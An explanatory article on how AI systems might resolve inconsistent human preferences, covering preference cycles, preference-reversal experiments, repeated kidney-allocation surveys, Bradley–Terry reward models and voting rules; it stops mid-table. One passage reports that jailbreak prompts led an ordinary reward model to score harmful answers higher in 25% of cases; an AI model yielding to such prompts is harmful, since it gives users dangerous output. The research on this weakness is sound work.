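# How an AI should resolve incoherent human preferences into a single judgment

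## What incoherent preferences are and how a system can resolve them

A preference is a person's comparison of two options, in which she favors one or is indifferent between them. Preferences are incoherent when no single ranking could produce all of them, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Psychologists have documented such patterns in ordinary people for more than fifty years. They are a problem for anyone who acts on another person's behalf, whether a doctor, a trustee or an AI system that gives advice and carries out tasks, because acting usually requires one answer. If the person's own preferences conflict, something other than those preferences may end up determining the answer.

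*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that much of the technical work on fitting AI to human values represents what a person wants by a utility or reward function, which assigns each outcome one number. Numbers always have a consistent order, so a designer who fits such a function to contradictory answers still gets a consistent ranking. The usual models allow for human error but treat it as random. Many contradictions are systematic, so more data does not average them away.

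### Rankings and the money pump

A ≽ B means that a person regards A as at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and she is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if A ≽ B and B ≽ A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the two conditions that economists normally place on a ranking. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

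*The Construction of Preference* (1995), psychologist Paul Slovic's review of two decades of experiments, adds a requirement that theorists long took for granted. A person's ranking should stay the same however someone describes the options and whatever elicitation method they use. Elicitation means getting people to state or reveal their preferences, such as through choices, ratings or prices.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer gives her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging 10 cents each time. She ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument assumes that stamps and money combine into packages she can compare, and that she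 will always pay something for a preferred swap, however much she has already paid.

A collector who foresees the whole scheme can refuse the first trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts this objection to the standard version and builds other versions that also work against people with foresight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with critics who deny that rational agents need global coherence. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the collector should give up at least one of her three preferences. It doesn't show which one, so settling the dispute would be of limited help to someone who has to resolve another person's cycle.

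### How people contradict themselves

Cycles can arise from sensible habits. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever she tastes no difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

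People can contradict themselves in a different way when they both choose between options and put prices on them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair, and after about an hour of other work they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time 127 of the students had chosen the safe bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward too little, whereas a direct choice has no such starting point.

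Lichtenstein and Slovic used a simple model to test whether carelessness could explain these reversals. In the model, a student truly favours the safe bet with probability *p*, and misreports that preference at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the results of their three experiments, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never exceed 0.25. Even at the closest value, *p* = ½, the two opposite kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, the kind the researchers had predicted made up 42.5% of responses and the opposite kind 3.1%.

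The pattern also persisted with real payoffs and repeated questioning. One student in the third experiment was offered a near-certain 400 points or an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600, and three times he chose the near-certain bet. Yet the transcript of his interview shows that he priced the long shot higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the near-certain bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven such students and pressed them to fix the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after seeing how a money pump would drain their points. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings.

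In a later experiment, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that only 10% of reversals came from cyclic preferences. The other 90% came from mismatches between people's choices and their prices, mostly because they priced the long shot too high to match their choices. Someone who trusted the prices could equally well call the choices too timid, so the mismatch doesn't show that the choices were the true preferences and the prices were mistakes. Economists eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But any consistent pattern would have avoided the penalties, so the traders may not have found a ranking they had held all along.

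Wording alone can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. In one group, 72% chose a program that would certainly save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

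Different people answered the two versions, so these figures show a difference between groups but not that any individual contradicted themselves. In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman came closer to showing individual contradictions. They gave 205 people several gambles, including two with the same prizes and overall probabilities, one of which was presented in two stages. Fewer than half made the same choice in both.

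Preferences also shift with time. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If her attitude to short waits stays the same, she will want to undo the second choice when day 50 arrives. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had people pick snacks a week ahead and then let them change their minds. Participants took far more unhealthy snacks to eat right away than they had chosen in advance. In a working paper, *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger found that 46% of people swapped at least one item in a food bundle they had chosen earlier, generally ending up with fewer vegetables and more calories.

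The earlier, healthier choice isn't necessarily the real one. When the experimenters later offered a way to lock in the advance bundle, 53% of people accepted, but those who had previously switched accepted less often than those who had not (44% against 60%). This weakens the case for imposing the lock on them for their own good. Preferences can also change over time without being contradictory. Someone who learns something new, or outgrows a childhood taste, can have a consistent ranking both before and after.

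Finally, people have second-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she did not want it. Her ranking of cigarettes against other things can still be transitive, so a test of transitivity will not detect the conflict. It becomes apparent when someone has to help her, because giving her a cigarette is different from helping her stop wanting one.

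### Gaps, and disagreements between people

A person's preferences are incomplete when, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one nor are indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find that her reasons do not settle which option is better. This differs from indifference because if she were exactly indifferent, adding a hundred dollars to one option would make her prefer it, and here it probably would not.

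A gap in a person's preferences doesn't contradict her other preferences, which may still fit a single ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that more information or reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that a person could close in several ways, and gaps that she cannot close at all. A resolver, the person or system that turns someone's attitudes into one answer, can easily mistake a gap for a contradiction. If someone with a gap between A and B has to choose, she may say A on Monday and B on Friday without having changed her mind.

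Disagreement between people is a separate problem from incoherence within one person. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for an AI model. Truthfulness, the most popular value, appeared in 49% of the answers, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. Each respondent might still be consistent. Combining their wishes raises questions of fairness because each person has a claim, and it is not obvious that fairness applies in the same way to one person's conflicting answers.

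Respondents in the same study often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A simple A-or-B comparison cannot record this distinction, so two answers from one person that look contradictory may be about different situations.

### Whether there is a ranking to find

Inconsistent answers may have no consistent ranking behind them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions over several years. On some issues the answers changed so randomly that he concluded many respondents had no view and had picked an answer only because an interviewer asked. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. Averaging many non-attitudes produces a number that doesn't measure anybody's opinion.

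Constructed preferences are more orderly. Slovic argues that people often form a preference while they answer, using whatever the question makes prominent. He cites preference reversals as evidence, and compares this view to that of a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. In one experiment he describes, participants tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer; 41% reversed in this way. People look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air are nobler. Setting a price requires a figure, which is easier to find for a computer because computers are sold on the market.

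The people in that study were not answering at random, and many could no doubt have defended either answer. This makes constructed preferences harder to deal with than noise. If a resolver pools the answers to ten questions about choices and two about prices, the result favours clean air, and reversing the proportions favours the computer. Slovic's claim, however, is about decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about surgery, careers or the environment. People probably don't construct their aversion to being burned each time somebody asks. How much of a person's ranking exists before they are asked probably varies by topic.

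### Ways to resolve the conflict

Aggregation combines the conflicting responses by a rule. Letting the majority decide each comparison can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose a person ranks three options A-B-C on one criterion, B-C-A on a second and C-A-B on a third. Then A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Coherence-restoring aggregation avoids this by using a rule that always returns one consistent ranking or score. For example, engineers train reward models to turn people's comparisons of AI outputs into a single score for each output.

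True-self attribution keeps the conflicting attitudes thought to express who the person really is and discounts the rest. It might count a smoker's wish to quit, for example, but not her craving. Philosophers who want to base welfare on preferences often filter them similarly, down to a "core" that matters for the individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that paternalism is hard to avoid if someone else determines the core.

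Idealization replaces what a person wants with what she would want if she deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Preference purification is a similar approach that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs the preferences thought to lie behind them. The persistent difficulty is that nobody can directly observe what a person would want under such conditions. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers five objections to views of this type, including that they assume a rational agent hidden inside the person and that reconstructing her informed preferences is not feasible.

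A system can also leave the conflict open by asking the person, declining to decide, or giving a partial answer. A full ranking is often unnecessary. Someone who knows she prefers A to each of four alternatives can choose A without ranking the other four.

### Why coherence is too weak a standard

A resolver needs a standard beyond consistency, because even an alphabetical ranking is consistent. Tversky and Kahneman complained in 1981 that rational choice theorists had adopted coherence as their only criterion to avoid having to justify values, and so could tell people to remove inconsistencies but not how to do it. Tversky and Kahneman suggested asking "What will I feel then?" rather than "What do I want now?" That may be good advice, but it gives future experience an authority that the person might not grant it.

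If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, her preferences form a cycle. There are six ways to rank the three options without ties, all of them coherent. Three of these rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each keep two of her preferences and overturn one. The other three keep only one, so requiring the result to stay as close as possible to what she said rules them out. The remaining rankings are tied, and each puts a different option first. If she strongly prefers A to B and B to C but barely prefers C to A, that is a reason to pick A-B-C, provided she accepts strength of feeling as the right tiebreaker. If nothing in her attitudes breaks the tie, whatever does comes from outside her. A value judgment that enters the result from the method or the resolver, rather than from the person, is an imported value judgment.

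One can look for such imports in any method by holding the person's responses fixed, changing the method in some respect that her own attitudes do not settle, and seeing whether the result changes. It does for the students with the two bets, who get the safe bet if the resolver goes by their choices and the long shot if it goes by their prices. Sometimes the dependence on the method is harmless, because little is at stake or because the person would be content with either result.

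A resolver can make the result depend on something the person never settled without moving it toward the resolver's own values. Breaking every tie by tossing a coin does this, since the coin does not favour anyone's outlook. But an adviser who dislikes gambling with lives, and therefore treats the "lives saved" wording of the disease problem as the clearer one, pulls the answer toward her own view, perhaps without noticing. Agreement between the result and her values is only weak evidence of this, since she and the person may think alike. A better test is to give the same responses to resolvers with different values and check whether their answers differ in the direction of those values.

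## Kidney allocation and the same moral question asked ten times

Several patients can often use the same donor kidney, but only one can have it. Some researchers want software that helps with these decisions to reflect the public's moral views. They show people pairs of imaginary patients, ask who should get the kidney, and fit a rule to the answers. These surveys almost always ask each question once, so researchers can't tell whether the same person would answer differently next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked some of the questions up to twenty times.

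The researchers recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. Many people dropped out, and the results cover the 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

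Three of the six repeated pairs were easy by design. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 5 years and had none. More than 99% of answers favoured A, and participants almost never switched. The hard pairs set the features against each other, as in this one from the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
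| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

Participants chose Patient A in 53% of their answers. On average, they departed from their own more frequent answer 14% of the time. The other two hard pairs in that study gave similar figures, and Boerstler and colleagues put the range across both studies at about 10–18%. This rate can never exceed 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for all twenty answers would score about 41% on average, so the average participant was roughly a third of the way from perfect consistency to chance. Some participants split their answers evenly on a hard pair, while five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

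The researchers estimated how much priority each participant gave each patient, and people changed their answers more when the two priorities were close. The number of features that differed between the patients did not explain the changes, since the easy pair differed in all five features, just as the hard ones did. Participants also took longer over their unusual answers. On the pair in the table, they spent 9 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and almost 14 when they gave the other one.

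Boerstler and colleagues also measured consistency using the pairs that appeared only once. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then had the models predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people.

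Much of this disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. When the researchers ran the same procedure on an artificial decision-maker that followed a fixed rule without error, its session models agreed on only 89% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap, about nine percentage points, as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a person who kept the same priorities but wavered on close calls, as the artificial decision-maker never did, would also produce session models that disagree.

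### From answers to a rule

To turn one participant's answers into a rule, a designer first chooses the features and expresses each as a number. The designer then chooses a form for the utility function that scores the patients. The usual choice is a weighted sum, in which each feature has a weight β and the weights do not depend on one another. The Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many reward models, links the scores to the answers:

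log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β × (A's value − B's value)

P(A) is the probability that the participant chooses A, and the sum runs over the features. A computer finds the weights that make her answers most probable. The system then gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant's fitted weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.45 for a dependent and 0.25 for each year of waiting, and that work hours and body weight have no effect. In the pair above, B leads by 1.0 on years of life, and A leads by 0.95 on the other two features together. B's total score is therefore 0.05 higher, which corresponds to a 51% chance that she would choose B. The fitted model captures her wavering quite well, but the last step discards it, because a rule that picks the higher score gives B the kidney every time.

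Changing the form of the utility function can reverse the result. In a weighted sum, each extra year of life counts equally. The designer could instead use a logarithm, so that each further year counts for a little less. If the difference between 5 years and 25 is worth the same in both versions, the difference between 10 and 20 is worth 0.86 in the logarithmic version instead of 1.0. Patient A then wins by 0.09 and gets the kidney every time. If the participant's answers fit both versions about equally well, they give no reason to use one rather than the other. By choosing a formula, the designer imports a value judgment, because the choice decides for her how quickly extra years lose value, a moral question she may never have considered.

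People often do not decide by weighted sums. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, using two of Boerstler and colleagues' hard pairs. Ten applied thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because she did not want to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it approached five years, when survival on dialysis becomes less likely. Many said that assigning weights best described what they did, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) explores models based on such rules of thumb, and one of its simulated decision-makers takes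 the logarithm of years of life.

Even a better formula for scoring patients may miss what a person cares about. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. Someone who wants kidneys shared fairly between groups can't tell who should get a particular kidney without knowing who got the others. If she picks patient A in one session and patient B in the next, she may be applying a consistent view that single comparisons cannot record. They also prove that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of their own model, in which conflict between a person's priorities shows up only as random noise in her choices.

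### Why an answer changes

A changed answer could be noise, meaning that the participant has a stable preference but sometimes misreports it. She could also have changed her mind. Or she may have no settled view about these two patients, in which case neither answer reflects a preference she already held.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain much. Careless people would also have slipped on the easy pairs, and they would not have taken longer over their unusual answers. In the second study, participants could press "go back" before confirming each choice, but they did so in under 2% of trials, even on the hard pairs, so few of the answers were slips they noticed at the time. But noise can arise without carelessness. A person with fixed priorities may misjudge which of two nearly equal totals is larger, and she too would be slow and inconsistent on exactly the hard pairs.

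The link with difficulty therefore fits both noise and the lack of a settled view. The evidence for it also has a technical weakness, because Boerstler and colleagues estimated difficulty partly from the same repeated answers whose stability they wanted to explain. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 participants, estimated difficulty only from the other pairs, and still found the link. Their participants changed 6–20% of their answers, depending on the pair.

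If people change their minds for reasons, the new answer should usually last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this with six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They asked 288 people to rate each sacrifice on a seven-point scale, then to rate it again about a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, and 14% of judgments crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Most of the participants then rated the dilemmas a third time, and those who had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who changed.

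Most of those reversals do not look like reasoned changes of mind, though people may forget a passing thought that changed their answer. But four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews did revise an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

We often can't tell from people's choices alone whether they changed their answers after reflection or because they were tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, nearly half the participants belonged to groups that relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a system should trust their later answers, or they may have been getting tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system needs people's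 reasons as well as their choices.

### Asking more questions

If changed answers are noise, more questions should help. Active learning chooses them efficiently. After each answer, an algorithm selects the pair of patients likely to reveal the most about the person's utility function. These tend to be close pairs, since answers to the easy ones are easy to predict, but close pairs are also where the person's answers are least stable.

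*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared active learning with asking about random pairs, using simulated respondents. When the respondents had fixed priorities and made more errors on close pairs, the better of two active-learning methods learned faster than random questioning. When their priorities fluctuated from one answer to the next, it kept its advantage only if the fluctuations were small. If a respondent adopted completely new priorities partway through and the patients had many features, active learning did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse, because it still relied on answers that reflected the old priorities. It also lost its advantage when the respondent's way of deciding differed greatly from the form of the fitted model, for example when she followed a decision tree and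 the algorithm assumed a weighted sum.

Every simulated respondent had a utility function at the moment of answering, so the simulations provide little evidence about someone who has no view on a close pair. An algorithm that keeps asking such a person will still fit a function to her answers, and may lead her to construct the preference it is meant to measure.

### Letting people flip a coin

A survey can instead let people decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient. The other group, of 62, could also answer that a coin flip should decide, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

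The results suggest that people can be undecided even when they don't see two options as about equal, contrary to a common assumption. In the first group, where everyone had to choose, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes. In the group that could choose a coin flip, that patient received 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, or 89% if flips are ignored. If undecided people split evenly when they had to choose, the first group's figure should also have been about 77%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin sided with the majority about 71% of the time when they had to choose.

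McElfresh and colleagues give an example in which two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. Consistent answers to a repeated forced choice therefore do not establish that a person has a settled preference. Someone could pick the lighter drinker twenty times out of twenty without thinking that one drink should decide who gets a kidney.

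The researchers then tested several models of when people use the coin. In the simplest, a person flips when the difference between the two patients' scores falls below a threshold, λ. In others, she flips when both patients are highly deserving, when neither is deserving enough, or when neither is better in every respect. No model fitted everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the simplest model fitted best for 27%, the "both deserving" model for 21%, and a neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, for 28%. These rankings are rough because the researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit each model, but they suggest that different people may flip the coin for different reasons.

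To help separate indifference from a gap, a survey could test whether the participant keeps wavering when one of the two patients would get an extra year of life. The hundred dollars in the emigration example serves the same purpose.

### Language models on the same choices

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave kidney choices from several of these human studies to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models usually matched the majority on easy pairs, but most of them often disagreed with it on Boerstler and colleagues' hard pairs. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

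The models also combined features more rigidly than people did. In a comparison of eight types of patient, 289 people generally put age ahead of drinking habits, but they could favour an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. If a hospital used a language model to settle cases its staff were unsure about, the choice between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker could therefore depend on which company's model it had bought. Asking a model about its moral judgments may not reveal such priorities in advance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that language models assess moral responsibility much as people do, but do not act on those assessments when they allocate scarce medical resources.

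Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. For the models, which answered each pair 60 times, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, so the gap is not evidence that the models were more certain than an individual would be. A better comparison is how often people and models chose to flip a coin when Dickerson and colleagues offered that option. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so far less than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

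Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 answers from the participants in *Indecision Modeling*. The best model's accuracy in predicting people's other answers rose from 58% to 77% when the options were the two patients, and from 45% to 66% when they included a coin flip. That is about as good as a simple decision tree trained on the same answers. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they picked a patient in over three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip. They could not have matched every person's indecision, because they had no information about whose answer they were predicting.

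## Reward models that turn conflicting comparisons into one score

Most of the kidney studies fitted a separate rule to each participant, but language model developers usually fit a single rule to comparisons pooled from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict their picks by scoring each response, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

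The scores come from the same Bradley–Terry formula as in the kidney studies, with a single score, *s*, for each response in place of a weighted sum of features:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick A half the time. If A leads by one point, it predicts 73%. As before, fitting finds the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, by minimising the sum of −log P over those picks. In a reward model, a neural network computes each score from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

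This procedure produces a ranking even from contradictory data, but the scores fit badly. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a simple case in which people prefer response 1 to response 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each time by two to one. For the formula to predict a two-to-one preference, the favoured response's score must be higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Three such leads add up to 2.08, but the leads around any loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so anyone who saw only the scores would think people were indifferent.

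*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the general rule that scores can reproduce the data exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if people have compared every pair, a majority cycle of any length implies a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to detect one. Xing tested the log odds rule on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models, and found more circularity than sampling noise would produce. Because those votes come from many people, each person's preferences might still be consistent.

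A reward model that can't distinguish two responses must give them the same score, which hides any preference cycle that depends on the difference between them. Dong and colleagues show that making finer distinctions preserves more information about individual comparisons but exposes more cycles. In their experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

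### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking a reward model learns when the answers it is fitted to conflict. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model never sees. This can be who is answering, the day of the week, the criterion she had in mind, or a momentary misjudgment. Their result therefore covers one person's conflicting answers as well as disagreement within a group.

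Bradley–Terry fitting provably ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average rate at which an option wins against the others. The proof assumes that the developer asks about all pairs equally often, has unlimited data and puts no restrictions on the scores. The term "Borda count" comes from an old voting rule that gives each candidate points for its position on every ballot.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to any score improves the result. This means each option's predicted wins, over all comparisons, must equal its actual wins. Of any two options, the one with the higher score has more predicted wins, because the formula gives it a better chance against every third option and more than an even chance against the other. Ranking options by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, regardless of which opponents each option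 beat.

The fitted score also doesn't reflect how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students, while a minority would benefit greatly from the information. The fitted scores rank including the information below leaving it out, even though including it has the higher average benefit. The same can happen within one person. Suppose she would mildly prefer to skip a medication reminder on four days out of five, but badly needs it on the fifth. If her choices reflect this, the fitted score favours skipping the reminder.

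Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average strength of preference from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which option was preferred but not by how much. Using strength of preference to break a cycle therefore requires another source of information.

Their alternative gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number, so conflicting judgments produce a wide range. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two.

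They also collected "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Judging each response by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13% in the better version of the method, with little loss of accuracy on harmless requests. But a designer who uses the bottom of the range has decided that caution should win whenever the criteria conflict. Few people would object to that for jailbreaks, but someone torn between a safe holiday and an adventurous one might.

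### Two rules, two rankings

Suppose a person compares each pair of three options 100 times, perhaps over several months. Her answers, in the middle column, form a cycle:

| Comparison | Times she picked the first option | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70 | 58 |
| B over C | 60 | 48 |
| C over A | 55 | 43 |

A has 115 wins, 70 against B and 45 against C. C has 95 and B has 90. The fitted scores are about 0.20 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.13 for B, so they rank C above B. Each predicted win rate differs from her answers by about 12 percentage points. With 100 answers per pair, sampling error is typically about 5 points, so her answers are very unlikely to come from three fixed scores with Bradley–Terry noise.

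The Kemeny rule instead chooses the ranking that matches the most answers. Here that is A-B-C, which matches 175 of her 300 answers. C-A-B matches 165, and A-C-B, the ranking from the fitted scores, matches 155. Both rules put A first, so the difference matters only when A is unavailable. A system that follows the scores then gives her C, although she picked B over C 60 times in 100.

The scores have some justification if all her answers are noisy measurements of one underlying quality. B lost heavily to A, while C narrowly beat A, so C's better record would be evidence that C is better than B. Chess ratings use results against common opponents in the same way. But her answers fit that assumption poorly. If she compares B and C on grounds that have nothing to do with A, it is hard to see why A should affect the result.

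The outcome also depends on how often the designer asks each question. If the designer had asked about B and C 200 times and she had picked B at the same rate, 120 times to 80, the fitted scores would rank B above C, even though her attitudes would be the same.

Fitted scores can contradict a person's choices even when those choices contain no cycle. Suppose someone picks A over B 52 times in 100, A over C 55 times, and B over C 90 times. Her majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but B gets the highest score because it has 138 total wins to A's 107. Xing shows how uneven attention can produce this pattern. Perhaps C contains a serious error that is obvious next to B but easy to overlook next to A. A and C then split nearly evenly because the difference is hard to see, and the formula cannot distinguish this from a small difference.

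*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies pairwise majority consistency, a requirement that would rule out this result. If the majority comparisons form a ranking, the scores must reproduce it. Dong and colleagues report that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce this requirement. It does not apply when the majority comparisons contain a cycle, because they then do not form a ranking.

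A developer could use a different rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs loss functions that correspond to the Kemeny rule and to the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents each option beats by a majority. In the table above, every option beats exactly one opponent, so the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that exact Kemeny rankings are hard to compute, while the Bradley–Terry loss is smooth and easy to minimise. That is a good engineering reason to use the Bradley–Terry loss, but it isn't evidence about whether this person prefers B or C.

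### Repairing a cycle with the fewest changes

Often the person answered each question only once, so there are no counts. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the pseudonymous writer niplav proposes repairing inconsistent preferences with as few changes as possible. The method represents each preference as an arrow from the better option to the worse one. A program goes through every possible ranking, counts the arrows it would have to delete or add to produce that ranking, and returns the one that needs the fewest changes.

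For the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, this again produces the three-way tie between A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking takes two changes, because the program deletes one arrow and adds its reverse. If the program tries the rankings in alphabetical order and keeps the first one that needs the fewest changes, it ranks A first because of its label.

Ties of this kind are common. niplav computed the repairs for all possible sets of preferences among four options and found an average of about 3.4 equally close rankings. The average rose with the number of options. If a person has no preferences among four options, all 24 rankings are equally close, but the program still gives her one because it treats missing preferences as a defect to repair.

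niplav also asks whether adding a preference changes a person's views more than removing one. The answer matters if the result may contain gaps. The program could then delete two arrows from the cycle and keep only A over B, leaving C unranked. If additions and deletions cost the same, this ties with the full rankings. If additions cost more, the partial result wins, and if deletions cost more, a full ranking wins. The choice of weights expresses a view about whether it is worse to ignore something a person said or to put words in her mouth.

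One reader commented that removing a preference might count as 1.5 times as bad as adding one, and that people's own preferences about how to resolve their conflicts should influence the result. Using those preferences would help when people have them. For example, someone may well prefer to keep their firmest judgments, and a designer can then ask which those are.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

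All of these rules treat each answer as a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this first. They divide the responses of annotators, the people who rate AI outputs, into four types:

| Type | Where the response comes from | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
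| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task, or the question works badly | Fix the question or screen annotators |
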